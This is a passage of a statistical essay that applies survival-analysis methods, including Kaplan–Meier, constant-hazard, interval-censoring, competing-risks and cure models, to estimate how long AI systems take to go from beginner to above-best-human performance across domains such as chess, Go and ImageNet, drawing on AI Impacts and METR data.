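Lists of the tasks people do at work depend less on what interests AI researchers. For example, the US Department of Labor's O*NET database breaks occupations down into tasks. A random sample of these would include many physical and social tasks and very little chess. It would leave out unpaid activities, and the researcher would have to decide in advance whether cleaning a hotel room is one domain or several.

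Few of these tasks have a scale on which anyone has compared people with machines. A researcher could pay beginners and experts to do them now and test current AI on the same scale, but most machines from 1990 are no longer available to test. For many tasks, the study would have to start with AI's current performance and track it from there. Some crossings would have unknown start dates, and many would remain unfinished for years.

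## How should unfinished crossings and uncertain dates be counted?

An unfinished crossing should count for the years it has lasted so far. If AI has spent 22 years within the human range without passing the best humans, that domain helps estimate how many crossings last longer than 10 or 20 years, but not how many last longer than 30. An uncertain date should count as a range of possible dates instead of a single year. Survival analysis has standard methods for both problems, and six domains are enough to show how they work.

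AI has finished four of the six crossings. ImageNet took 3 years, Go at least 30, draughts about 38 and chess about 49. The other two are unfinished. AI Impacts had placed robots within the human range on some manipulation tasks by January 2015, and that crossing has therefore lasted at least 11 full years. StarCraft had lasted 22 years when Korzekwa assessed it in October 2020. The crossings have different endpoints, and nobody drew them from a sampling frame, so the results below illustrate the methods and are not estimates of how long AI takes to cross the human range.

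### Two shortcuts that fail

The simplest way to handle the two unfinished domains is to drop them, which leaves a mean of 30 years. Another is to treat them as if they had finished when they were last checked, at 11 and 22 years. This lowers the mean to 25.5 years, so including two slow domains makes AI look faster.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) faced the same choice in *SATzilla*, which predicts which of several programs will be quickest at deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Some runs take milliseconds and others take weeks, so the researchers stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds. They had compared both shortcuts with a method that treats the cutoff as a lower bound on the run time, and found both significantly worse.

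That method came from the statisticians Schmee and Hahn. It starts by treating the stopped runs as if they had finished at the cutoff and fits a model to all the runs. It then uses the model to estimate how long each stopped run would have taken, given that it had already lasted 1,200 seconds, and fits the model again with those estimates. The new model gives longer estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing.

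The same study shows the limits of this correction. Xu and colleagues had 4,811 formulas but dropped the roughly 32% that none of their seven programs could solve in time. This was reasonable for choosing between programs, because a formula that none of them can solve gives no reason to prefer one. But the average time on the remaining formulas would understate how hard the full set was, however carefully the researchers handled the stopped runs. A study of crossing times could make the same mistake if it counted StarCraft correctly but left out machine translation.

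### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The most widely used way to estimate a survival function is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, according to Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published it in 1958. It breaks a long crossing into shorter stretches and uses, for each stretch, every domain that somebody was still observing:

1. List the durations at which a crossing finished, from shortest to longest.
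2. At each duration u, count the domains still at risk. These are the ones that finished or were last checked at u years or later. Call this number r(u).
3. Count the crossings that finished at u. Call this number d(u).
4. Work out 1 − d(u)/r(u), the share of the domains at risk that went on past u.
5. Multiply these shares together to get the survival estimate.

In symbols,

Ŝ(t) = product of [1 − d(u)/r(u)] over all completion times u up to t.

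For the six domains, the calculation is:

| Years since entry | Domains at risk | Crossing that finishes | Share that go on | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | ImageNet | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 3 | Go | 2/3 | 0.56 |
| 38 | 2 | Draughts | 1/2 | 0.28 |
| 49 | 1 | Chess | 0 | 0 |

The number at risk falls from six to three between the first two rows because ImageNet finished and observation of robots and StarCraft ended at 11 and 22 years. Those two domains raise the estimate at three years because both lasted longer than that. They don't affect the later fractions because neither has been observed into its thirtieth year.

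Another way to reach the same answer is to give each domain a weight of one sixth. When observation of robots ends at 11 years, the method divides their weight equally among the four domains still at risk. When observation of StarCraft ends at 22 years, the method divides its increased weight equally among Go, draughts and chess, which end up with 5/18 each. ImageNet keeps its original 1/6. The estimator assumes that robots and StarCraft will turn out like the domains that were still at risk when observation of them stopped. This assumption fails if observation tends to stop in domains where progress has stalled.

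The mean crossing time is the area under the survival curve:

(3 × 1) + (27 × 5/6) + (8 × 5/9) + (11 × 5/18) = 33 years.

This is three years more than the mean of the finished crossings. The median rises from 34 years to 38. The first figure is halfway between the times for Go and draughts, and the second is where the curve first drops below one half.

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The usual standard error, known as Greenwood's formula, is

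SE(t) = Ŝ(t) × √(sum of d(u)/[r(u)(r(u) − d(u))] over all completion times u up to t).

At 30 years the standard error is 0.56 × √(1/30 + 1/6), or about 0.25. Two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range of 0.06 to 1.05, although a share cannot exceed one. A common adjustment that keeps the interval between zero and one gives about 0.07 to 0.88. Even if the six domains were a random sample, they would be compatible with nearly all crossings finishing within 30 years or with hardly any finishing.

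The zero at 49 years is also misleading. It appears because chess, the longest crossing in the data, is finished. If chess were still unfinished at 49 years, the curve would stay at 0.28, and the data would show only that the mean was at least 33 years. The Nelson–Aalen estimator adds up the fractions d(u)/r(u) to estimate the total hazard so far, then converts that into survival. For the same six domains, it puts 37% of crossings above 38 years and 14% above 49, where the curve gives 28% and none. The two estimators nearly agree in large samples, so the difference here comes from having so few domains.

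### Assuming a constant hazard

An analyst who is willing to assume a constant hazard can use a simpler formula:

hazard = completions / total years at risk.

The six domains have four completions in 3 + 30 + 38 + 49 + 11 + 22 = 153 years, so the hazard is 4/153, or about 0.026 per year. The mean crossing time is the reciprocal, 38 years, and the median is 27.

The formula gives the hazard that makes the data most probable. If the hazard is λ, a crossing that finished after T years contributes a factor of λe^(−λT) to the probability of the data, and one that was unfinished after c years contributes e^(−λc). Multiplying the six factors gives λ⁴e^(−153λ), which is largest when λ is 4/153.

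Schmee and Hahn's repeated fitting gives the same estimate. It starts with the mean of 25.5 years from the bad shortcut. Under a constant hazard, an unfinished crossing should take another 25.5 years on average, however long it has already lasted, so the method gives robots 36.5 years (11 so far) and StarCraft 47.5. The mean of all six rises to 34. Repeating the calculation raises it to 36.8, then 37.8, and it settles at exactly 153/4, or 38.25 years.

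With only four completed crossings, the estimate of the mean crossing time depends heavily on chance. If four random events are observed, the usual 95% interval for the expected number is 1.1 to 10.2. The corresponding range for the mean crossing time is 15 to 140 years, which doesn't account for errors in the dates or in the choice of domains.

The assumption of a constant hazard looks doubtful. Wang and colleagues point out that under this assumption the logarithm of the survival function falls in a straight line. Here, the Kaplan–Meier curve falls nearly six times as steeply on this scale between 30 and 38 years as between 3 and 30, because three of the four completions come late. This might mean that AI becomes more likely to finish a crossing as the years pass, but four completions are too few to tell. Length-biased sampling might also explain it.

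Both estimates also depend on how many unfinished domains the compilers missed. The following table adds ten invented ones to the six.

| Domains added | Kaplan–Meier mean | Constant-hazard mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 years | 38 years |
| Ten, unfinished after 11 years | 37 years | 66 years |
| Ten, unfinished after 45 years | 44 years | 151 years |

The Kaplan–Meier mean barely rises when the extra domains are young, because they affect only the step at three years. It cannot exceed 49 years as long as chess is the longest case and has finished. The constant-hazard mean has no such ceiling, so it rises much more. Reporting only one of these means could easily mislead readers about how much the missing domains matter.

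### A precedent from mathematics

Nobody seems to have published a survival analysis of how long AI takes to cross the human range. The nearest precedent is AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator to solved and unsolved conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. AI Impacts compiled the list in 2014, recording when each conjecture was proposed and, where applicable, resolved, and updated it in 2020. The results fitted a constant hazard closely, with half of the conjectures resolved within about 100 years.

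The curve reached zero at 750 years, for the same reason the curve for the six AI domains reaches zero at 49 years. AI Impacts left that last point out when it fitted the constant hazard, because the spreadsheet function it used could not take the logarithm of zero. But it thought the point looked reasonably consistent with the fit.

This dataset has an advantage over the lists of AI crossings because it could include conjectures that were still unsolved. But AI Impacts limited its finding to conjectures that people remember as notable and warned that various biases had probably distorted it. A conjecture made in 1750 and proved in 1751 is less likely to be remembered as a conjecture than one that stayed open for two centuries, so the estimated half-life may be too long.

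The update offers a way to test this. If the half-life is 100 years, about 4% of the conjectures that were open in 2014 should have been resolved by 2020. The test starts with a list of open conjectures and follows them forward, so it would not depend on remembering old ones that were proved quickly. An equivalent study of AI would list domains where the crossing is unfinished now and check them again in a few years.

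### METR's human baselines

METR faced a similar problem when it timed skilled people on tasks to calculate AI systems' time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rated most tasks by the geometric mean time of the successful human attempts. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product.) In the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

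Kwa and colleagues had reasons for leaving out the failures. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or give up for no clear reason. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess or quit early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Such failures are weak evidence of how hard a task would be for an AI system.

But some people probably failed because the task was hard, and excluding them makes the task look shorter. Kwa and colleagues expected the bias to be worst on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. If METR rates a ten-hour task at six hours, an AI system that completes it gets too little credit, so the researchers thought they might be underestimating AI progress. Leaving out unfinished crossings has the opposite effect, because it makes AI look faster at crossing the human range.

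In July 2025, METR adjusted for failed attempts when it compared time horizons in different fields. It defined the length of a task as the total time people would be expected to spend if they tried it one after another until someone succeeded. Suppose two people solve a problem in two and four hours, and two others give up after three and eight. The successful attempts alone have a geometric mean of 2.8 hours, but the four people spent 17 hours and produced two solutions, so the expected time per solution is 17/2 = 8.5 hours. This is the same calculation as the constant-hazard estimate, with hours of work in place of years at risk and solutions in place of completions.

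METR often had less information than this. For OSWorld, the test of computer use, it knew the length of the human demonstrations and that people had succeeded on about 72% of the tasks. It divided the lengths by the success rate, which raised the estimate for every task by 38%. In the invented example, the same shortcut divides the three-hour average by one half and gives six hours instead of 8.5. The shortcut gives the right total only if failed attempts last as long on average as successful ones.

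METR also adjusted its times for two sets of mathematics problems. It did not adjust them for its own software tasks, because some of the failures there had little to do with difficulty, and it acknowledged that this might make time horizons on those tasks look short compared with other fields. Whether to adjust depends on why people stopped. Failures from boredom are poor evidence of difficulty, but leaving out people who got stuck makes the task look easier than it was. An AI domain that researchers have stopped working on requires a similar judgement.

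Some of METR's tasks had no successful human attempts. The formula would divide by zero for these tasks, so METR's researchers estimated their lengths themselves. An analyst would have the same problem with a set of AI domains that had no finished crossings, and could calculate a lower limit on the typical crossing time but not an upper one.

### Dates known only within limits

The calculations so far use a single figure for each finished crossing, but the records support only ranges:

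| Domain | Entry | Completion | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 or 2006 | 40 or 49 years |
| Draughts | 1956 to 1962 | 1994 | 32 to 38 years |
| Go | 1968 to 1987 | 2017 | 30 to 49 years |
| ImageNet | About 2012 | About 2015 | 2 to 4 years |

Each end of the ImageNet range allows for a total of one year of uncertainty because researchers measured progress mainly through an annual contest. Dates that give only the year create a similar margin. For example, a crossing dated 1998 to 2018 could have lasted from 19 to 21 years.

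The draughts range is a year wider than the table on the AI Impacts page suggests. The table lists programs as reaching beginner level before 1961, but the evidence in the text is a 1962 game in which Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. The evidence for 1956 is weaker, because AI Impacts partly relied on a report that IBM's share price rose by fifteen points after the company showed the program to shareholders, which is little evidence of how well the program played.

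The Kaplan–Meier mean is 29 years and the median is 32 if each finished crossing is assigned its shortest possible time. With the longest possible times, the mean is 38 years and the median 49. Uncertainty in the dates therefore changes the median by 17 years, far more than the four-year change from including the two unfinished domains.

The statistician Bruce Turnbull described a method in 1976 that uses the ranges directly. Each domain gets an interval of possible crossing times, and an unfinished domain gets an interval with no upper end. The method then looks for the distribution that makes all the intervals most probable:

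1. Find the stretches where the intervals overlap most tightly. For the six domains these are 2 to 4 years, 32 to 38 years and 40 to 49 years.
2. Start by giving each stretch an equal probability.
3. Divide each domain among the stretches that its interval covers, in proportion to their current probabilities. Go, for example, is split between 32 to 38 years and 40 to 49 years.
4. Add up the shares in each stretch and divide by the number of domains to get new probabilities.
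5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the probabilities stop changing.

The method assigns no probability to a duration of 31 years, even though Go might have taken that long. Durations of 32 to 38 years fit Go equally well and also fit draughts, so moving the probability there always improves the overall fit.

In this example the method settles after one round. It assigns one sixth of the probability to the stretch from 2 to 4 years, and five twelfths each to the stretches from 32 to 38 and from 40 to 49. Survival is therefore 0.83 from 4 to 32 years, 0.42 from 38 to 40, and zero from 49 onward. The method cannot show where within each stretch the drop occurs. The median lies between 32 and 38 years, and the mean between 30 and 37.

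This range covers only the uncertainty about dates, so an analyst still has to add the sampling error, which is much larger for six domains. Even with a poor sample, this range would be narrower than the range from the shortest and longest times, because the method chooses a single best set of probabilities.

### When both ends are uncertain

If AI entered the human range in a domain between years a and b and completed the crossing between years c and d, the crossing took between c − b and d − a years. The width of that range is the sum of the uncertainties in the two dates. Suppose chess programs might have entered the human range between 1950 and 1957 and passed the best players between 1997 and 2006. The crossing then took between 40 and 56 years, and the 16-year uncertainty is the sum of seven years for the entry date and nine for the completion date.

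Reducing both dates to a single range of durations also loses information. A crossing of more than 53 years would require both an unusually early start and an unusually late finish. If every date in each period is equally likely and the two dates are independent, the probability of such a long crossing is about 7%. Using only the range of 40 to 56 years, and treating every duration in it as equally likely, would give 19%. It is therefore better to keep the two dates separate and consider their possible combinations.

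The range for Go reflects a missing fact, since a good enough record of early programs would show when one first beat beginners. For chess, both completion dates are well documented, and the choice between them depends on whether passing the best human means winning a match or having a higher rating. An analyst should do the calculation once for each definition, rather than average over the two dates, and apply the same definition to the other games each time. In the six-domain example, using 1997 for chess reduces the Kaplan–Meier mean from 33 years to 30.5.

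### Domains first measured partway through

Researchers sometimes begin measuring AI only after it has entered the human range. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson found no program from before 1996, and the 1996 program was already close to expert level, so the crossing may have taken longer than the 20 years from 1996 to 2016.

If nobody had written a program before 1996, AI passed beginner level and came close to expert level in the same year, and 20 years is a fair figure. But researchers may not have published earlier, weaker programs, or earlier image-processing methods may already have been better than an untrained person. In either case, AI entered the range at an unknown earlier date, and 20 years is only a lower bound.

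An analyst who takes the second view should record the domain as "more than 20 years". It then enters the calculation in the same way as an unfinished crossing, even though AI has reached the top, because the total duration has a lower limit but no known upper limit.

The choice makes a large difference in a small dataset. Adding retinopathy to the six domains as a crossing that took exactly 20 years lowers the Kaplan–Meier median from 38 years to 30, while adding it as "more than 20 years" leaves the median at 38. The mean is 31 years in the first case and 34 in the second.

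It is risky to guess the missing dates from a smooth curve, because scores did not rise steadily between 1996 and 2016. Johnson lists a 2007 program that was worse than the 1996 one at both catching disease and recognising healthy eyes. Another, from 2013, caught 97% of diseased eyes but cleared only 59% of healthy ones. Some of these programs were tested on different images, so the figures are hard to compare, but extending a line backwards from them would still not give a reliable date for beginner level.

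The 18-year figure for limit hold'em in *AI Performance on Human Tasks* has the same weakness and is best recorded as "at least 18 years".

### Domains that join late

A domain can also join the dataset years after AI entered the human range, even if the date AI entered is known. Statisticians call this *late entry*, meaning late entry into the study. If a researcher started following unfinished domains in January 2015, Go would be among them, because programs had been crossing the range for at least 28 years without finishing. If AI had finished crossing it in 2010, the researcher would not have included Go.

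This study therefore could not have included a Go crossing that finished before 2015. The 28 earlier years should not count as time at risk, even though AI was within the human range. Medical statisticians call such a period *immortal time*, because a patient has to survive it to be in the study. Go's time at risk should run only from January 2015 until AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, a little over two years.

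Suppose AI entered 100 domains in 1960 and crosses each with a constant hazard and a mean crossing time of 30 years. In 2000, a researcher finds the 26 or so domains that are still unfinished and follows them until 2026, by which time about 15 have finished. The 26 domains spend a total of roughly 460 years at risk during the study. Dividing that by the 15 crossings gives a mean of about 30 years, which is correct.

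If the researcher counts from 1960 instead, each of the 26 domains gains 40 years in which the researcher could not have observed it finishing. The total rises to about 1,500 years and the estimated mean to about 100 years, more than three times the true figure. The 74 missing domains, which finished before 2000, would have supplied the completions for those extra years.

The correction for the Kaplan–Meier estimator changes *r(u)*, the number of domains at risk *u* years after entry. A domain that joins the study *a* years after entry counts in *r(u)* only if *u* is greater than *a* and no greater than the domain's crossing time or last check. Under a constant hazard, the correction is to leave out the years before the domain joined.

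Robots in the six-domain example may need this treatment. They joined the list in 2015, but AI may have entered the human range earlier. If it did so in 1990, robots would be at risk only from year 25 to year 36, so they would no longer count among the domains at risk at three years but would at 30. The Kaplan–Meier mean would barely change, from 33.0 years to 32.7. The constant-hazard mean would stay at 38 years because robots would still supply 11 years at risk. If the analyst wrongly added the 25 years before 2015, the constant-hazard mean would rise to 44.5 years.

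### Matching the calculation to the way a domain was found

Wang and colleagues write the probability of censored data as a product with one term per case. The same approach works for the other kinds of record. In the table, S and F are again the unfinished and finished shares, and f is the rate at which crossings finish, as a share of all crossings per year.

| What the analyst knows | Term for that domain |
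|---|---|
| The crossing took T years | f(T) |
| It was unfinished after c years | S(c) |
| It took between l and u years | S(l) − S(u) |
| It joined the study after a years and was unfinished after c | S(c)/S(a) |
| It is listed only because it finished, after T years in a window of w | f(T)/F(w) |

The choice of term depends on how the compiler found the domain as well as on its dates. If someone searches for unfinished domains in 2026 and adds one that AI entered in 2006, both a and c are 20 years. The term is then S(20)/S(20), which equals one, so the domain has no effect on the estimate until someone checks it again. Adding many unfinished domains at the last moment and counting all their past years as time at risk would make crossings look much longer without adding any evidence.

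The six-domain calculation used f(T) for the finished crossings, which assumes the compilers would have listed chess and Go whether or not AI had finished crossing them. If the compilers listed them only because AI had finished, the right term is f(T)/F(w). Under a constant hazard, the four finished crossings then fit best with an infinite mean, as they did when analysed alone. Adding the 11 unfinished years for robots cannot make that mean finite, because an unfinished crossing always fits a longer mean at least as well as a shorter one. The same dates can therefore give a mean of 38 years or no finite mean, depending on why the domains were chosen.

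The older AI Impacts survey provides a very small sample that avoids this problem. In January 2015 it included two domains, Go and robotic manipulation, where AI had entered the human range but not finished crossing it. AI finished crossing in Go a little over two years later, but has still not finished in robotic manipulation after nearly twelve. That is one completion in about 14 combined years at risk, which implies a mean crossing time of about 14 years if the hazard is constant. The 95% interval runs from less than three years to more than 500.

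## How can abandoned domains, and domains AI may never cross, be modelled?

Analysts can model both kinds of domain only by making an assumption about crossings that nobody observed to the end. The Kaplan–Meier calculation for the six domains did this by using Go, draughts and chess to represent robots and StarCraft. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, describe the general assumption that, at any point in a study, people who have dropped out face the same future risk as those who remain.

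The assumption that observation stops for reasons unrelated to how soon a crossing would have finished usually holds for a fixed closing date, because the date cuts off fast and slow crossings alike. It usually fails for abandonment, because researchers tend to leave a domain for reasons to do with AI's progress in it. Statisticians call this failure *informative censoring*.

### Hopeless tasks and nearly solved ones

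Researchers may drop a task because AI is making no progress, or because AI is so close to the top that nobody is interested in the last few points. Suppose AI entered 100 domains in the same year and crossed 20 in the first ten years. Researchers then abandoned 40 of the other 80 and kept working on the remaining 40, and AI crossed 20 of those in the next ten years.

AI crossed half of the domains that researchers kept. The Kaplan–Meier estimator applies that proportion to all 80 domains and estimates that AI had not crossed 40% of them after 20 years. The true share depends on what happened in the 40 domains that nobody followed.

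| Why researchers left | What AI would have done in those 40 by year 20 | True share unfinished | Error in the estimate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task looked hopeless | Crossed none | 60% | Makes AI look too fast |
| The task looked nearly solved | Crossed all 40 | 20% | Makes AI look too slow |

If researchers abandoned domains for both reasons, the errors partly cancel. They cancel exactly if AI would have crossed 20 of the 40 domains, but the records would be the same however many it would have crossed.

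*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives a medical example of the second kind of error, from research on how long patients stay on a drug. Patients who respond badly may be more likely to move to another hospital, where the study loses track of them, and they are also more likely to stop taking the drug. If the analyst assumes that the lost patients were as likely to stay on the drug as everyone else, patients will seem to stay on it longer than they do.

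For AI, both reasons are plausible, and a flat benchmark curve seldom shows which one applied.

### Abandonment as a competing event

Another approach is to treat abandonment as a competing event, meaning one that makes the event of interest impossible (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018, *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*). Someone who dies of heart disease, for example, can no longer die of prostate cancer.

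AI can still pass the best humans after a domain is abandoned, but nobody will record the crossing. Abandonment therefore fits the definition if the analyst wants to predict recorded crossings.

Suppose AI crosses each domain at a rate of 1/30 per year and researchers abandon it at the same rate, regardless of how well AI is doing. The combined rate is 1/30 + 1/30 = 1/15 per year, so a domain lasts 15 years on average before AI crosses it or researchers abandon it. Since the two rates are equal, half of the domains end in a crossing and half in abandonment. The completed crossings take 15 years on average, but they would average 30 if researchers never abandoned a domain.

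This shortfall is separate from truncation. It would remain even if the compiler waited until every domain had been either crossed or abandoned, because a slow crossing gives researchers more time to leave. Including the time spent on abandoned domains corrects it. With 100 domains, the total time at risk is 1,500 years and there are 50 crossings, so the estimate is 1,500/50, or 30 years, which is correct.

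A second field could have the same crossing rate but three times the abandonment rate, at 1/10 per year. Only a quarter of its domains would end in a crossing, and those crossings would take 7.5 years on average. A reader who saw only the finished crossings would think AI was twice as fast in the field where people gave up sooner.

### The rate of crossing and the chance of having crossed

Abandonment also separates two quantities that people easily confuse. The hazard of crossing is a rate among domains that are still at risk, which excludes the abandoned ones. The probability of having crossed by a given date is a share of all the domains AI entered. If c is the rate of crossing and a the rate of abandonment, both constant, the probability of a recorded crossing within t years is

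[c/(c + a)] × [1 − e^(−(c + a)t)].

In the first field, where both rates are 1/30, the answers to three natural questions are:

| Question | Quantity that answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI finishing the domains researchers still work on? | Hazard of crossing | About 3.3% a year |
| In what share of domains will someone have seen AI finish within 30 years? | Probability of crossing, with abandonment | 43% |
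| What share would AI finish within 30 years if nobody gave up? | Probability of crossing, without abandonment | 63% |

A common mistake is to censor the abandoned domains, calculate a Kaplan–Meier curve, and give the resulting 63% as the answer to the second question. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock show how large this error can be by estimating the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease among 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein. Censoring the patients who died of other causes gave 30.7%, while treating those deaths as competing events gave 23.5%.

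The error also exaggerated the difference between groups. In a comparison group from the general population, correcting it lowered the estimated risk only from 23.2% to 20.2%, because fewer people in that group died of other causes. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 3.3. A comparison between games and robotics could go wrong in the same way if researchers abandon one field more often than the other.

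A factor can even change the probability of an event while barely changing its hazard. Austin and colleagues found that, among patients in hospital with heart failure, those with cancer were clearly less likely to die of heart disease. Cancer made almost no difference to the rate of death from heart disease among patients who were still alive, but patients with cancer more often died of something else first. Similarly, cutting a field's funding could lower the share of its domains that anyone sees AI cross, even if AI's rate of crossing in the surviving projects stayed the same.

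The third question is the hardest because it concerns a world nobody has observed. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* notes that the usual calculation answers it only if the competing events are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, showed that nobody can answer it from the data without some such assumption. The 63% figure is right for the invented field because its researchers give up at random. But the same records could come from a field where researchers give up mainly on hopeless tasks, and where AI would have crossed the human range on far fewer tasks.

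The question of how soon AI would cross the human range if no task were abandoned also needs more detail. Young and colleagues describe a world in which someone has "somehow eliminated" the competing events. No doctor can eliminate every other cause of death, but a funder could prevent a task from being abandoned by paying people to keep working on it. How soon AI crossed the human range would then depend on how many people the funder paid.

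Changes in abandonment can also distort the hazard of crossing. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* starts from the puzzle that the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically. The two diseases probably have related causes, so the success against one may partly explain the lack of progress against the other. Similarly, if AI researchers became more willing to persist with difficult tasks, the hazard among domains under study would fall even though AI had become no worse at any of them.

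### Weighting the domains that researchers kept

If an analyst knows why researchers abandoned some domains, similar domains that they kept observing can represent the abandoned ones. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* does this by giving each remaining domain a weight of one divided by its probability of still being under observation.

In the example of 100 domains, suppose that at year ten scores were rising in 40 of the 80 unfinished domains and flat in the other 40. Suppose also that researchers kept most of the rising domains and few of the flat ones.

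| Scores at year ten | Domains | Kept | Crossed by year 20 | Weight | Crossings after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 40 | 30 | 18 | 40/30 = 1.33 | 24 |
| Flat | 40 | 10 | 2 | 40/10 = 4 | 8 |

The weighted total is 32 crossings out of 80, compared with 40 under the unweighted method. The share still unfinished after 20 years therefore rises from 40% to 48%. The correction goes in the expected direction, since researchers mostly left domains where AI was making little progress.

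Real abandonment happens year by year, so the weight builds up over time. The formula in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, adapted to domains, is

weight after v years = 1/[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pᵥ)],

where p₁ is the probability that researchers abandon the domain in the first year, p₂ the probability that they do so in the second if they have not already left, and so on. Ten years at 5% a year give a weight of 1.7, and ten years at 20% give 9.3. A few domains that survived against the odds can therefore dominate the result.

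Estimating these probabilities would require a yearly history of each domain. The most useful records would be the number of teams working on it, including those that failed to improve the score, and the money and computing power they used. The analyst would also need to know how fast scores had been rising, how far they were from the best human score, and whether a newer version of the test had appeared.

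Adjusting for abandonment would require descriptions of each domain over time, not only at entry. A domain that looked promising in 2010 may have looked hopeless by 2015, and researchers would have acted on the later impression. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* makes a similar point about a long Japanese trial of a cholesterol drug, in which about 10% of patients left follow-up early. An analyst could adjust for the patients' condition at the start, but their later test results might also have influenced who left.

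*Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists the other conditions. Every kind of domain must have some chance of remaining under observation, and the analyst must have measured everything that affects both abandonment and the outcome. The first condition fails if researchers always abandon a domain after five years without progress, because no domain of that kind remains to be given extra weight. The second is hard to meet when companies keep their failed experiments private, because a manager who has seen ten unsuccessful training runs knows more about the task's prospects than an outsider who has only the public scores.

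### Domains AI may never cross

The calculations so far assume that AI would finish every crossing if people kept working on the domain and tracking AI's progress. This assumption is false for some domains. In noughts and crosses, for instance, a careful adult already plays perfectly, so AI can match the best human but never surpass them.

Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar possibility since the 1940s, when they began to model patients who had been cured and would never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain the standard version, which divides the population into two groups. For crossing times, let q be the never-crossing share and S_c(t) the survival function of the domains that AI will eventually cross. Then

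S(t) = q + (1 − q) × S_c(t).

As t grows, S_c(t) falls to zero and the whole curve levels off at q.

Suppose AI never crosses 40% of domains, and crosses the rest at a constant hazard with a mean of 20 years. The median over all domains is the time at which half are still unfinished:

0.4 + 0.6 × e^(−t/20) = 0.5, so t = 20 × ln 6, or about 36 years.

Among the domains that AI eventually crosses, the median crossing time is 20 × ln 2, or about 14 years. A complete list of finished crossings, compiled centuries later, would still have this median. The mean over all domains is infinite, because AI never finishes crossing some of them.

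The overall median is very sensitive to the share of domains AI never crosses. If that share were 45% instead of 40%, the median would rise to 48 years, and at 50% or more there would be no median.

"Never" can mean that AI has almost no chance of crossing a domain within the period that matters to the analyst. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend a similar reading of the "cured" group in medical studies of deaths from any cause. Nobody in those studies is literally cured, so they interpret the group as people whose risk becomes negligible after long enough. A new general method could change AI's chance of crossing a domain, so an estimate of the never-crossing share from one era may not hold in the next.

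### Telling "never" from "not yet"

A crossing that will finish after the data end leaves the same record as one that will never finish. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) gives this as the reason the cured share cannot be estimated when follow-up is too short. The next table compares the previous example with a world in which AI eventually crosses every domain, with a constant hazard and a mean crossing time of 37 years.

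| Years since entry | Crossed, if AI never crosses 40% | Crossed, if AI crosses all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 24% | 24% |
| 20 | 38% | 42% |
| 50 | 55% | 74% |
| 100 | 60% | 93% |

After ten years, a researcher with 100 domains would expect 24 crossings in either world. After 20 years, the expected difference is only four crossings, which could easily be due to chance. The worlds differ clearly after 50 years, but AI entered very few domains that long ago.

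Medical studies can succeed where this one would fail because they often follow patients for much longer than the disease usually takes to return. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined 261 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, for up to 7.3 years. They recorded when treatment failed, the disease came back or the patient died. The last such event came at 4.6 years, after which the estimated share of patients without one stayed at 33%. Their model estimated that 32% were cured. When they cut the data off after one year, the share without an event was still falling.

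In the fitted cure model, half of the uncured patients had an event within about six months, and the longest follow-up was about 15 times that. For crossings with a median of 14 years, the same ratio would require about 210 years of observation.

Even less demanding standards require decades of follow-up. One rule in the tutorial requires S_c divided by S to be below 0.05 at the end of follow-up. In the example with a never-crossing share of 40%, meeting this rule would take 78 years, slightly longer than the 75 years since the first attempt at a draughts program. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) mentions a looser rule, under which follow-up is sufficient once fewer than 10% of the patients expected to die of their cancer are still alive. Applied to crossings, this rule would take 46 years to meet.

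Their method estimates how much more follow-up a study needs. It compares the height of the Kaplan–Meier curve at its end with the cured share estimated by a fitted model, and a large gap suggests that the study stopped too soon. But the method relies on the model using the right shape for the curve, and very different shapes fit the crossing times on the AI lists almost equally well.

Judging by eye is no safer. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that people can mistake a long flat stretch for the final level and overestimate the cured share. In the example, taking the last point of the curve as the never-crossing share would give 76% after ten years and 62% after 20, when the true share is 40%. For the six AI domains, the same method would give zero, or 28% if chess were still unfinished.

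The way people check for events can also affect the result. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients with up to 1.6 years of follow-up, in which active checks ended after one year. The full data gave little visual evidence of a cured group, but the first year's data alone suggested there was one. An analyst studying AI domains could similarly produce a false plateau by taking the absence of news to mean that AI hadn't finished crossing the human range.

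Errors in the estimated cured share also don't always bias other results in the same direction. According to Silva-Resende and colleagues, short follow-up often makes the estimated cured share too high. But when researchers fitted cure models to six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date, the early estimates of average survival could be too high or too low, with no way to predict which.

### Limits that need no assumption about the lost domains

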